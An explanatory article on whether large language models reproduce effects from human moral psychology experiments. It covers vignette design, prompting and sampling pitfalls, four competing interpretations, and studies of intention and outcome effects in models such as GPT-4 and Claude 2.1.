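# Do language models reproduce the effects found in human moral psychology?

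## How a moral psychology experiment is run on people and on a language model

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge actions right or wrong and one another praiseworthy or blameworthy. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which participants read a short story about someone who does something, or fails to do something, and then answer a question such as how much blame that person deserves. By changing one detail of the story and comparing the answers, psychologists have found regular shifts in judgment. For example, people tend to judge harm done on purpose more harshly than the same harm done by accident. Researchers have run many of these experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving them the same stories and questions. They disagree about whether models reproduce the human results, partly because "reproduce"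 can mean several different things.

### The vignette

A vignette is a short story followed by a question. Take an invented one. Mara is stacking crates beside a walkway in a warehouse, and her colleague Tom is about to pass. In one version she wants the stack to fall on him; in another she believes it is safe. The crates then either fall and break Tom's arm or stay where they are. Crossing the two details gives four versions, a layout that psychologists call a two-by-two design. Participants rate how much blame Mara deserves, from 1 (none) to 7 (a great deal). Suppose their average ratings are these:

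| | Tom is unhurt | Tom's arm is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Mara believes the stack is safe | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Mara wants it to fall on him | 5.0 | 6.0 |

An effect is the change in the average judgment when one feature of the story changes and the rest stays fixed. A main effect is that change averaged over the versions of the other feature. The average judgment is (5.0 + 6.0) / 2 = 5.5 when Mara wants to hurt Tom and (1.5 + 3.5) / 2 = 2.5 when she does not, so the main effect of intention is 3.0 points. The main effect of the injury, calculated the same way, is 4.75 − 3.25 = 1.5 points.

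The injury adds 2.0 points when Mara meant no harm but only 1.0 when she did. This 1.0-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on another feature of the story. Without it, the last cell would have been 7.0. Since 7 is the top of the scale, some of an interaction like this one may come from participants being unable to give a higher rating.

Real collections of vignettes work the same way on a larger scale. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gathered 206 stories from 24 published papers, 62 of them about whether an act was morally permissible, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. In many of these stories, changing a few words greatly shifts people's answers.

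It is hard to change one feature of a story and keep the rest fixed. In one story from *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), an architect called Noor renovates a park, which deprives residents of it for a while. In the version about failing to act, Noor does not stop a colleague from renovating it. This version also adds a second person, whose project it now is, so a difference in ratings could come from Noor's inaction or from the colleague's involvement. Other imbalances are easier to check beforehand. Earlier work had found that a severe harm can overshadow every other feature, so Fränken and colleagues first had 80 people rate how bad the harms were and how good the benefits were, and kept only the mild versions for the main experiment.

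### One version or several

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version. With 200 people, 50 would read each version of Mara's story, and none could compare it with another. This makes the results noisier, because some people judge more harshly than others and chance may put more of them in one group. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several versions, so the experimenter can compare answers from the same person. But someone who reads about Mara twice can notice what has changed, guess what the experimenter is testing and adjust the second answer in light of the first. Fränken and colleagues used a within-subjects design in which each of their 100 participants rated 16 stories, two for each of eight conditions.

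A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe it as a function that takes in a prompt and returns an answer, so anything meant to influence the answer has to be in the prompt. Chat applications appear to have memory because they resend the earlier conversation with each new message. A researcher who opens a new conversation for each version of the story is therefore running something like a between-subjects experiment. Putting all four versions into one conversation is the within-subjects counterpart, and the model's earlier answers then become part of the prompt for the next. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns against reading much into consistency between such answers. If an accident of wording produced the first answer, the later ones may agree with it only because the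 model is continuing a coherent text.

Language models also allow a design that is impossible with human participants. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a researcher can clear the model's context between trials. The same simulated character can then judge all four versions of Mara's story with no memory of having seen the others.

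Published comparisons sometimes use different designs for people and models. In Fränken and colleagues' study, each participant went through all eight conditions, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-2 answered each prompt separately. This difference in design may explain part of any gap between people and models.

### Putting the question to a model

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the usual prompt for imitating participants, which gives a description of a person or group (the persona), then the vignette or other stimulus, then the questionnaire. Many studies leave out the persona, but it can make a large difference. Nie and colleagues placed sentences such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist" before the question and counted how often the answers of an early OpenAI model, a version of GPT-3.5, fell into the same category as people's (yes,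 no or ambiguous). On the moral stories, the model matched people 32.3% of the time without a persona, 37.1% with the best persona and 18.5% with the worst. The margins of error are wide because there were only 62 stories, but the choice of persona clearly affected the results.

Details that no human participant would notice can also change a model's answers. Lin reports an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. A careful study therefore presents every version of the scenario in each format, to separate the effect of Mara's intention from the effect of formatting.

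How researchers get an answer depends on the kind of model. A base model has only had pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. If asked how much blame Mara deserves, it may well continue with another question or more of the story. Researchers therefore end the text where the answer should begin and compare the probabilities the model gives to possible continuations. For a yes-or-no question, Nie and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one, then compared the result with the share of people who said yes. This comparison is convenient, but a probability of 0.7 from one model and a majority of about 70% among 25 people are different kinds of quantity.

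A fine-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, so a researcher can ask it questions directly. Nie and colleagues did this with chat models, but they caution against comparing those results with the ones they computed from probabilities. Many recent fine-tuned models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The rating then depends on that reasoning, which can differ between runs, so a researcher has to repeat the whole process many times to see how the ratings vary. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adds that the reasoning text is itself generated output and may not accurately describe what produced the answer.

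Repeated answers differ because the software draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the probabilities that the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose that after Mara's story a model gives the rating 5 a probability of 0.6, the rating 6 a probability of 0.3 and the rating 4 a probability of 0.1. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one:

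p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as T approaches 0 the answer is always 5. The standard deviation of the ratings (their typical distance from the average) falls from 0.60 to about 0.43 and then to 0, although the model and the story stay the same. In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Lin attributes the remaining variation to rounding in the arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced updates of the model. Lin suggests collecting between 5 and 100 answers, depending on how much they vary, or sampling until the estimate is precise enough, say to within 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

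A model sometimes gives no rating, either refusing or replying that it depends. The wording of the question can also affect whether it answers. Lin cites work by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 would not commit itself when asked whether a character knew something, but answered correctly when asked whether the character more likely knew or did not know. Refusals distort the results most when they are more common in one condition than in another. If a model refuses 40 times in 100 when Mara wants to hurt Tom but twice in 100 when she does not, the two averages come from sets of answers that are not comparable, and the apparent effect of intention may partly be due to the missing answers.

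### Why 300 samples are not 300 participants

Suppose 300 people rate one version of Mara's story and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average is 1.5 / √300, or about 0.09, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.17 points on either side of the average. This formula assumes that each answer is a separate draw from the population of interest, which is true when the 300 people are chosen at random from that population.

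Three hundred answers from one model to one prompt are also separate draws, but they all come from that model's distribution of answers to that prompt. More draws give a more precise estimate of that distribution's average, but no information about how the model would answer a different wording, or how another model or a person would answer. Lin compares this to a single participant who reads 40 sentences and gives 40 responses. Counting those responses as 40 participants is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication, and it usually produces an interval that is much too narrow.

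How much too narrow can be worked out for a given case. Say a researcher wants the model's average rating across possible wordings, writes five of them and collects 60 answers to each. Let ρ be the share of the total variation that lies between wordings. With m answers per wording and n in all, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If half of the variation lies between wordings, 60 answers to each of five wordings have an effective sample size of 300 / (1 + 59 × 0.5), or about 10. Using more wordings would raise this figure, but collecting 600 answers to each wording instead of 60 would barely change it.

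Personas do not solve the problem. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* argues that characters simulated on one model cannot count as independent of each other, and that even separate language models are not fully independent. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models as a description of those models. For yes-or-no survey questions, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) estimates how many real respondents a model's simulated answers are worth. This effective human sample size depends on how far the simulated answers differ from people's answers.

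### Four standards for reproducing an effect

Lin asks that a model standing in for human participants match the variance, internal structure and correlations of the human data as well as the averages. For a vignette experiment, this can be broken down into four standards for the model's answers, each adding a requirement to the one before. To support the separate claim that a model reaches its answers the way people do, Lin would require evidence from interventions on the model's internal workings.

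A model passes the *same direction* test if the effect has the same sign in the model as in people. For example, a model's averages might be 1.0 and 2.0 in the top row of the table above and 6.5 and 7.0 in the bottom row. This model assigns more blame when Mara wants to hurt Tom and when he is injured, and the injury adds less blame when she wants to hurt him. It passes on both main effects and on the interaction.

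That model does not match the size of the human effects. Intention changes its answers by 5.25 points, compared with 3.0 for people, and the injury changes them by 0.75 points, compared with 1.5 for people. Overall agreement can hide such differences. Nie and colleagues found that newer models agreed with people more often across whole sets of stories but still weighed the individual features quite differently. The comparison also depends on how a study expresses size. Many studies divide the effect by the standard deviation of the answers. An effect of 1.5 points then becomes 1.0 if the standard deviation is 1.5, and 5.0 if it is 0.3, so a model whose answers hardly vary can show a very large effect even when its difference in points is the same as people's.

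*Same spread of answers.* A human average of 6.0 may come from many 7s and a few 3s and 4s. A model could match all four averages in the table but give almost the same rating every time, a pattern called variance collapse. Researchers can test for this separately from effect size only with rating scales, because on a yes-or-no question the percentage of yes answers already determines the spread.

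Researchers can test whether a model's judgments are related to one another as people's are. In Fränken and colleagues' data, the more strongly participants thought the agent of a story had intended the harm, the less permissible they found the action. GPT-4 and Claude-2 showed the same negative correlation across stories, but it was weaker. Relations across respondents, such as whether those who blame an agent most would also punish the agent most, are harder to test in a model because nothing links separate samples to a single respondent. The researcher can ask both questions in one conversation, but then the first answer influences the second. The researcher can also assign personas, but then partly creates the differences being studied.

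## Four views of what these replications show

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, so researchers can agree on the data but disagree about what they show. Some hold that models can stand in for human participants. Others hold that models distort human judgment, that they echo the studies in their training data, or that they match people's verdicts without sharing the psychology behind them. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the findings strikingly mixed and the field polarized. However, some of these competing views are compatible.

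### Models can stand in for participants

The best-known early evidence comes from Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023). They compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies with people's ratings. The bad acts ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that the model's ratings rise in a straight line with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues review this work before criticising it in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, and they say the agreement held across age groups and genders.

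A correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach than it looks. Suppose people rate half of the scenarios around +3 on a scale from −4 to +4 and the other half around −3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half. A program that could only sort good deeds from bad ones, and rated every good deed +3 and every bad one −3, would correlate with people at √(9 / 9.25), or 0.99. Dillion and colleagues' result shows that GPT-3.5 could tell kind acts from cruel ones and perhaps grade them, but it provides little evidence about whether the model reproduces the effects found in human moral psychology.

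Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested effects directly in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They built an archive of 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples in the United States, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a survey experiment, people see one of several texts at random and then answer questions. The team gave GPT-4 the same texts and answer scales, along with profiles of invented respondents. The profiles listed age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* in the German newspaper taz. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers to two texts. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. For a working-paper version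 with 476 effects, *AI Forecasting* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) reports a correlation of 0.85.

Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by then, so GPT-4 cannot have been repeating results from its training data. This is the best evidence for the stand-in view, because simulated participants are most useful where there are no human answers yet.

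GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large an effect would be. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology's economics school, notes that the predicted effects were around twice the real ones. This error does not lower the correlation. If the real effects are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the predictions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is exactly 1. But the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who trusted a doubled prediction would recruit about a quarter of the people needed. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once, and found lower correlations, though these were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. They conclude, fairly modestly, that models can aid experiments, for example in pilot testing or in choosing which interventions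 to try.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) make a bolder claim in *Centaur*, that a model trained on human choices can predict and simulate human behavior in "any experiment expressible in natural language". They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into plain text, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and called the collection Psych-101. Many of the tasks involve repeated choices, such as picking between slot machines with unknown payouts. To produce Centaur, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on this collection. They left its original parameters unchanged and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. They computed the training loss only on the tokens that recorded participants' responses, so the model learned to predict people's choices rather than the text of the instructions.

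The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of each experiment's participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and existing cognitive models, each built for a particular kind of task, 0.56. Taking e^(−score) gives typical probabilities of about 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57. The gain per choice is moderate, but Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

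The more interesting tests used experiments outside Psych-101. In one task from the training data, participants choose spaceships to search planets for treasure. Other researchers had run the same task with a story about magic carpets, and Centaur (0.51, where lower is better) again predicted people's choices better than Llama (0.63) or a cognitive model (0.61). Centaur and Llama share their pretraining, so text that both learned from cannot explain the difference. Centaur also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data, and they report good results on moral decision-making too.

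How far this carries over to moral vignettes is uncertain. In the main comparison, Centaur predicted each choice given the participant's earlier choices, but someone who reads one version of Mara's story may give only a single rating, with no earlier choices to draw on. In three tasks, Binz and colleagues instead gave Centaur its own earlier answers. In one of these, it reproduced the mix of strategies found among people, not just the average person's behavior, which is some evidence against variance collapse.

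Some studies simulate particular individuals. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a model use the interviews to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as each of them would. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that the model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for instance, the model gets 68% right. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* describes these simulated individuals, or digital twins, as a proposed remedy for the lack of variety among ordinary simulated participants. The remedy does not yet work reliably. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which the twins did not replicate the views of the people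 they were modelled on.

Wu and colleagues found fairly poor agreement between models and people across a wide range of controlled experiments, which counts against the stand-in view. They gave 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning, including moral judgment, to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. For each experiment, they calculated R², the square of the correlation between the model's average responses and people's. The best model averaged 0.59 on text experiments, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Dillion and colleagues' correlation of 0.95 is equivalent to an R² of 0.90, so agreement looks much weaker when the stories come from controlled experiments. Larger and newer models did better, although they improved more slowly here than in mathematics and coding. An R² of 0.59 may be high enough to use models for choosing which vignettes to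 pilot, but it is too low to replace participants with them.

### Models distort human judgment

Cheung, Maier and Lieder argue in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025) that models show human effects but exaggerate some of them, and also have biases that people do not. They suspect the cause is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. GPT-4's doubled predictions also fit this view.

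Assistant training can enlarge an effect found in people or add one that people do not show, and these are different faults. In the invented ratings of Mara's story, Tom's injury raises people's blame by 1.5 points. If a base model also shows a rise of 1.5 points and its assistant version shows 3.0, training has enlarged a human effect. Now suppose the assistant answers "no" both when asked whether Mara should report the accident and when asked whether she should keep it to herself. These contradictory answers come from a yes–no bias, a tendency to give one of the two words regardless of what it would mean, and not from an opinion about reporting accidents. If people do not show this tendency, assistant training has added an effect.

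The main argument for attributing an effect to assistant training is based on comparing a base model with the assistant made from it. The two share an architecture and pretraining, so if only the assistant shows the effect, the later training is the most obvious explanation. But researchers usually have to question the two in different ways, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.

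Other studies also suggest that models exaggerate effects, but there is less evidence about why. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) ran 156 published experiments from psychology and management on language models. According to the summary in Wu and Dreher's *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), the models reproduced main effects more reliably than interactions and often magnified effect sizes. Garcia and colleagues (2024), cited by Schröder and colleagues, found that the framing of a moral scenario shifted models' judgments more than people's. Neither result isolates assistant training as the cause. Wu and Dreher also found exaggerated effects, and they list the training text, the interpretation of prompts and the use of the rating scale as other possible causes. According to taz, human forecasters also overestimated the effects in Ashokkumar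 and colleagues' archive, which at least shows that predictors can exaggerate for reasons other than assistant training.

If base models showed equally large effects when asked in the same format, assistant training would no longer be a good explanation. If the effects were enlarged only when divided by the standard deviation of the answers, and not in raw points, the claim of distortion would also be in doubt.

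### Models echo the literature

Psychologists publish their vignettes and results, and discuss both at length. Any of this material may be in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. On the echo view, a model that reproduces a famous effect may be doing little more than continuing a vignette the way similar texts in its training data continue.

A small calculation shows how much this weakens a match as evidence. Say a model either has a general ability to judge stories as people do or can only repeat what resembles its training data, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a ratio:

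odds after the match = odds before × P(match | general ability) / P(match | repetition only)

Suppose a model with the general ability matches people 90% of the time. On a famous story, a model that only repeats its training data might match 80% of the time. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, and a match raises the probability of general ability from 50% to 53%. On a story unlike anything in the training data, the repeating model might match only 30% of the time. The ratio is then 3, and a match raises the probability from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 whenever repetition alone is enough to produce the match.

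Schröder and colleagues give a reason to expect repetition. A machine-learning system can generalise to new data that resemble its training data, and since language models learn from sequences of tokens, the resemblance that matters should be in the wording. A model trained on human-like answers to psychological questions would then produce text that looks right for similar questions, but it would not be guaranteed to give human-like answers to a question that is worded similarly but means something else. They argue that further training on human feedback does not change this, because it also works on text. They also object that researchers run studies to learn about something new, which is where models are least reliable. In line with this argument, when they changed a few words in 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios to change their meaning, people's ratings moved much more than the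 models' did.

Some results don't fit the echo view well. Training on one of the magic-carpet and spaceship tasks improved predictions for the other, although they share a structure and much less of their wording. Ashokkumar and colleagues' test on unpublished studies is harder to explain if models simply recall results. A weaker version of the echo view is still possible, because a new survey experiment often resembles older ones on the same subject, and a model could predict its outcome from those without having encountered the study itself.

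A third possibility lies between recall and a general ability to judge. Novels, court reports and advice columns are full of people blaming one another, usually more for deliberate harm than for accidents. A model could learn the effect of intention from such writing even if its training data contained no psychology papers. The echo view would be wrong about this effect if models showed it at about the usual strength when judging stories written after their training data ended, with plots and wording unlike those of the published vignettes.

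### Models match verdicts without the psychology behind them

Even a match on entirely new stories would not show how the model produced its ratings. A model could rate Mara's story by working out what she was trying to do and how bad that was, or by giving a high rating whenever the text mentions wanting something to fall on someone. Either method can reproduce all four averages. The two methods would give different ratings if Mara and Tom were rehearsing a stunt with foam crates and she wanted the stack to fall on him because that was the plan. People would presumably blame her very little, while the rule based on wording would still give her a 5 or a 6.

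Studies that compare more than moral verdicts provide evidence for this view. Wu and Dreher, for example, found that models ranked a whistleblower's moral character much as people did but attributed different motives to the whistleblower than people did. Comparing only the rankings would have suggested that the models had reproduced the human result.

Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) make a more general argument, which Schröder and colleagues give in simplified form. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations of behavior alone, a computational model that responds as people do to every possible input. Infeasible here means roughly that the computation required grows too fast for any realistic computer. Developers trained language models on observations with the computing power they had, so this training did not solve the problem, and the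 models must respond differently from people to some inputs.

A simple count illustrates the difficulty, though it is not the proof. A story with 20 details that can each take two forms has 2²⁰ versions, or 1,048,576. If every version gets a yes or a no, there are 2^1,048,576 possible patterns of answers, and seeing people's answers to 10,000 versions still leaves 2^1,038,576 patterns possible. A learner can only narrow these down by assuming that similar stories get similar answers. Its predictions then depend heavily on which stories it treats as similar, and Schröder and colleagues expect models and people to differ on this.

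The argument applies directly to Centaur, whose makers claim it covers any experiment that can be put into words. It is less damaging to a claim about a limited class of vignettes, because proving that failures exist does not show where they are or how common they are. They might all be in stories that no psychologist would think of writing. The argument also addresses only whether a match on every input is possible. Whether a match would explain anything is a separate question, and it raises the same problem as Mara's stunt, since quite different processes can agree on every case observed so far.

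Critics raise this second issue about Centaur as well. Schröder and colleagues cite Bowers and colleagues (2025), who object that Centaur has not faced difficult tests, that it lacks the limits of human cognition and so can behave in ways no person would, and that nobody knows how to extract a psychological theory from it. Harding and colleagues (2024) argue that even a model that mimics people in almost every case might fail in the next one, so researchers have to check its answers against human data, which they could simply use instead.

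Binz and colleagues do have evidence beyond choices. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to respond, accounting for more of the variation (0.58) than the same measure from Llama (0.40) or from cognitive models (0.38). They also used the model's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, and Centaur again did better than Llama. These results make it harder to say that Centaur has only learned the right outputs. But they fall well short of showing that Centaur and people use the same process, because two systems can carry correlated information and use it differently, and none of these scans concerned moral judgment.

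To refute the view that models match only people's verdicts, researchers would need to show that models' related judgments, such as what the agent intended or could have foreseen, also follow human patterns. They would also need to change a model's internal representation of, for example, the agent's intention, and show that the model's blame changes as people's does when their beliefs about that intention change.

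### Where the views part

A single model could support much of all four views. It might learn the effect of intention partly from published studies, give intention too much weight after assistant training, and reach the usual verdict by a process unlike a person's, yet still be useful for predicting which of two stories will draw more blame. The modest version of the stand-in view, which treats models as forecasting tools, is therefore compatible with the other three views. The ambitious version, which treats a model's answers as evidence about human psychology where nobody has tested people, is not compatible with them, because it depends heavily on whether the match comes from published studies and whether the process behind it is human.

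Distortion is a less serious problem for the stand-in view when it is regular, because researchers can correct for it. If predicted effects are always twice as large as they should be, a researcher can halve them, but needs human data to discover the pattern. Rescaling also cannot remove a bias that people do not have. The echo view and the view that only verdicts match are easier to separate than they seem, because a model might judge completely new stories as people do but by a different process, or might have seen every published vignette and still weigh intention the way people do.

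Several questions remain, and they need different experiments. One is whether the effects appear when the materials are properly controlled, which a correlation across hundreds of unrelated scenarios cannot show. If an effect is missing from controlled materials, that counts against both the view that models can replace participants and the view that they exaggerate what participants do.

The echo view predicts that the effects will be much weaker with new materials, at least when the stories share neither plot nor wording with the published ones.

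One question is whether the models' answers match people's in size and spread. Some exaggeration is acceptable if the models are used for forecasting, but not if they replace human participants. If the answers don't match, it also matters whether the fault was already in the base model or came from later training.

More matching verdicts will not settle whether language models and people judge by a similar process. Researchers also need ratings of motive and intention alongside the verdicts, stories in which a human way of judging and a shortcut give different answers, and experiments that change something inside the model.

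## Blame for what was intended and blame for what happened

When Mara believes the stack is safe and Tom passes unhurt, her act is neutral. If the crates fall and break his arm, she has caused an accident. If she wants them to fall on him, her act is a failed attempt when he is unhurt and an intended harm when he is injured. Young, Saxe and colleagues built a series of experiments on these four cases. Accidents and failed attempts are the most informative because the outcome doesn't match the intention.

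Young and Saxe (2011) illustrate the usual finding with a hunter. If he fires at a bird and hits his hunting partner, people generally forgive him and the legal penalties are minimal, but if he aims at his partner, people agree that he acted wrongly and deserves punishment. However, people differ in how much they excuse accidents. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports that adolescents living in institutions found accidental harm less permissible than a comparison group did.

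### Wrongness follows belief, while blame also follows the outcome

How much the outcome matters depends on what the experimenter asks. Cushman (2008) showed this in *Crime and punishment*, using stories that separate two parts of an intention, wanting the harm and expecting it. In one of them, Jenny and a partner are welding metal in a sculpture class. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and she either thinks the heat will reach it or doesn't. The metal then burns the hand, or the partner happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote eight such stories in eight versions each, and every participant read one version of each story. Separate groups of 160 people rated wrongness, permissibility, blame and deserved punishment. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation among the versions of a story each factor explained:

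| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Interactions and error make up the rest. The percentages understate the outcome's importance because they are based on squared effects. In a balanced design with two levels per factor, the ratio of two effects in points is the square root of the ratio of their percentages. The outcome's effect on blame was therefore √(22/50), or about 0.66, times as large as the effect of belief. For wrongness, it was √(3/62), or about 0.22, times as large.

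Ratings of wrongness and blame differed most for failed attempts. When Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, the failure lowered blame more than wrongness. When she burned her partner by accident, the burn raised blame more than wrongness. Cushman also found almost no interaction between intention and harm. Jenny's intentions affected blame just as much when her partner's hand was not burned as when it was. He had expected an interaction because, on the standard theory of blame, someone who causes no harm has nothing to answer for, so intentions should matter only when harm occurs.

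Cushman's explanation is that people make moral judgments by two competing processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an action and consider what the agent had in mind. If nobody is hurt, there is no harm to trace, so people judge the failed attempt mainly by Jenny's state of mind. To test this, Cushman changed the harmless versions so that the partner still lets go of Jenny's metal, but then picks up a different hot piece and is burned by it. Now there is a harm, and people who look for its cause will find that it wasn't Jenny. If the explanation is right, they should blame her less than when nobody was hurt, although she did the same thing.

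Blame ratings were much lower than in the first experiment, and whether the agent had caused the harm explained 56% of their variation. Wrongness ratings fell only slightly, and what the agent believed still explained 64% of their variation. Cushman also cites a brain-imaging study by Young and colleagues (2007), which found signs of conflict only for accidents, where one process would lead people to blame the agent and the other would lead them not to.

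### Two careless drivers

Cushman's stories specify what the agent believes, but many cases of negligence do not. In another of his examples, Hal and Peter drink at the same bar, drive away drunk and lose control on slick roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a young girl. Under Massachusetts law as Cushman describes it, Hal can expect a $250 fine, and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. Judging two agents differently because of an outcome that neither controlled is known as moral luck.

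The girl's death could raise Peter's blame in two ways. People may hold him responsible for the death itself. Or the death may change what they believe about his conduct, because an accident seems more probable once it has happened, and driving drunk then looks more reckless in Peter's case than in Hal's. This second route is a form of hindsight bias. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call it "backwards inference", from the outcome to the agent's mind. A rough formula separates the two:

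effect of the outcome on blame = c + b × h

Here c is the blame that the outcome adds directly, h is the amount by which it raises perceived negligence, and b is the blame that each point of negligence adds. With invented values of c = 0.5, b = 0.8 and h = 1.5, the outcome adds 1.7 points of blame. Someone who compares the two drivers can see that they drove equally badly, so h should fall to about zero, leaving only the direct 0.5 points.

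Human experiments fit this fairly well. According to *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023), Kneer and Machery (2019) found that the difference in judgments between bad and neutral outcomes shrinks greatly when participants see both. In Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), two groups estimated how probable a bad outcome was, learned what happened, and then rated the probability again, along with the agent's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment. The groups' first estimates did not differ, but the group that learned of a bad outcome then gave higher ratings on every measure except recklessness. The effects were about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

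When other participants saw both outcomes, the effects were small for everything except blame and punishment. Comparing the outcomes removes most of the hindsight bias, but some moral luck remains. People who can see that two agents were about equally negligent still blame the unlucky one more.

### Outcome effects in models

Almeida and colleagues ran both of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments on four models from 2023: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b. The experiments were part of a set of eight studies, one of which tested the side-effect effect. For each experiment, they asked for 100 responses from each model, at temperatures between 0.85 and 1.2, and told the models to return only numbers, without reasoning.

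In the single-outcome version, the model first estimated the probabilities. The team then returned its answers along with the outcome and six questions. After a bad outcome, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave higher ratings on all six. Cohen's d ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, compared with at most 0.83 in people, though part of this gap reflects how little the models' answers varied. Gemini Pro showed the effect only for the two probability questions, but it gave just 28 valid responses. Llama 2's estimates already differed between the groups before it received the outcome (d = 0.60). Chance could explain this, and so could the 46 responses the team had to discard, if more of them came from one group than the other.

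The second experiment put both outcomes into one conversation, which tests whether comparison shrinks the outcome effect in models too. GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern. Its ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between the outcomes, while blame and punishment stayed clearly higher after the bad one. In the formula above, h was close to zero and c was not. Claude 2.1 moved in both directions at once, as its values of Cohen's d show:

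| Claude 2.1's rating | One outcome per conversation | Both outcomes in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective probability | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

In Llama 2, the outcome effect grew for every judgment except subjective probability, meaning how likely the agent should have thought the bad outcome was. Gemini Pro showed no significant effects, but it again gave few valid responses. So comparison weakened hindsight bias in two or three of the four models, but it strengthened moral luck in Claude 2.1 and Llama 2.

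There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The second experiment also left out the preliminary estimates, so the two designs differ in more than the number of outcomes shown. Equal negligence ratings within one conversation may only reflect consistency with the earlier answers. GPT-4 did not copy all its numbers, since its blame ratings differed, but it gave an objective probability of 50% for both outcomes in all 99 valid runs, which looks more like a default answer than an estimate. A cleaner test would include the same preliminary questions in both designs and reverse the order of the outcomes in half of the conversations.

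More recent evidence on outcomes concerns practical choices rather than blame. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested 11 current models with a design much like the four cells, crossing good and bad decisions with success and failure. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent used either the more or the less reliable of two tools, then succeeded or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full record of both tools, then chose which tool to use next.

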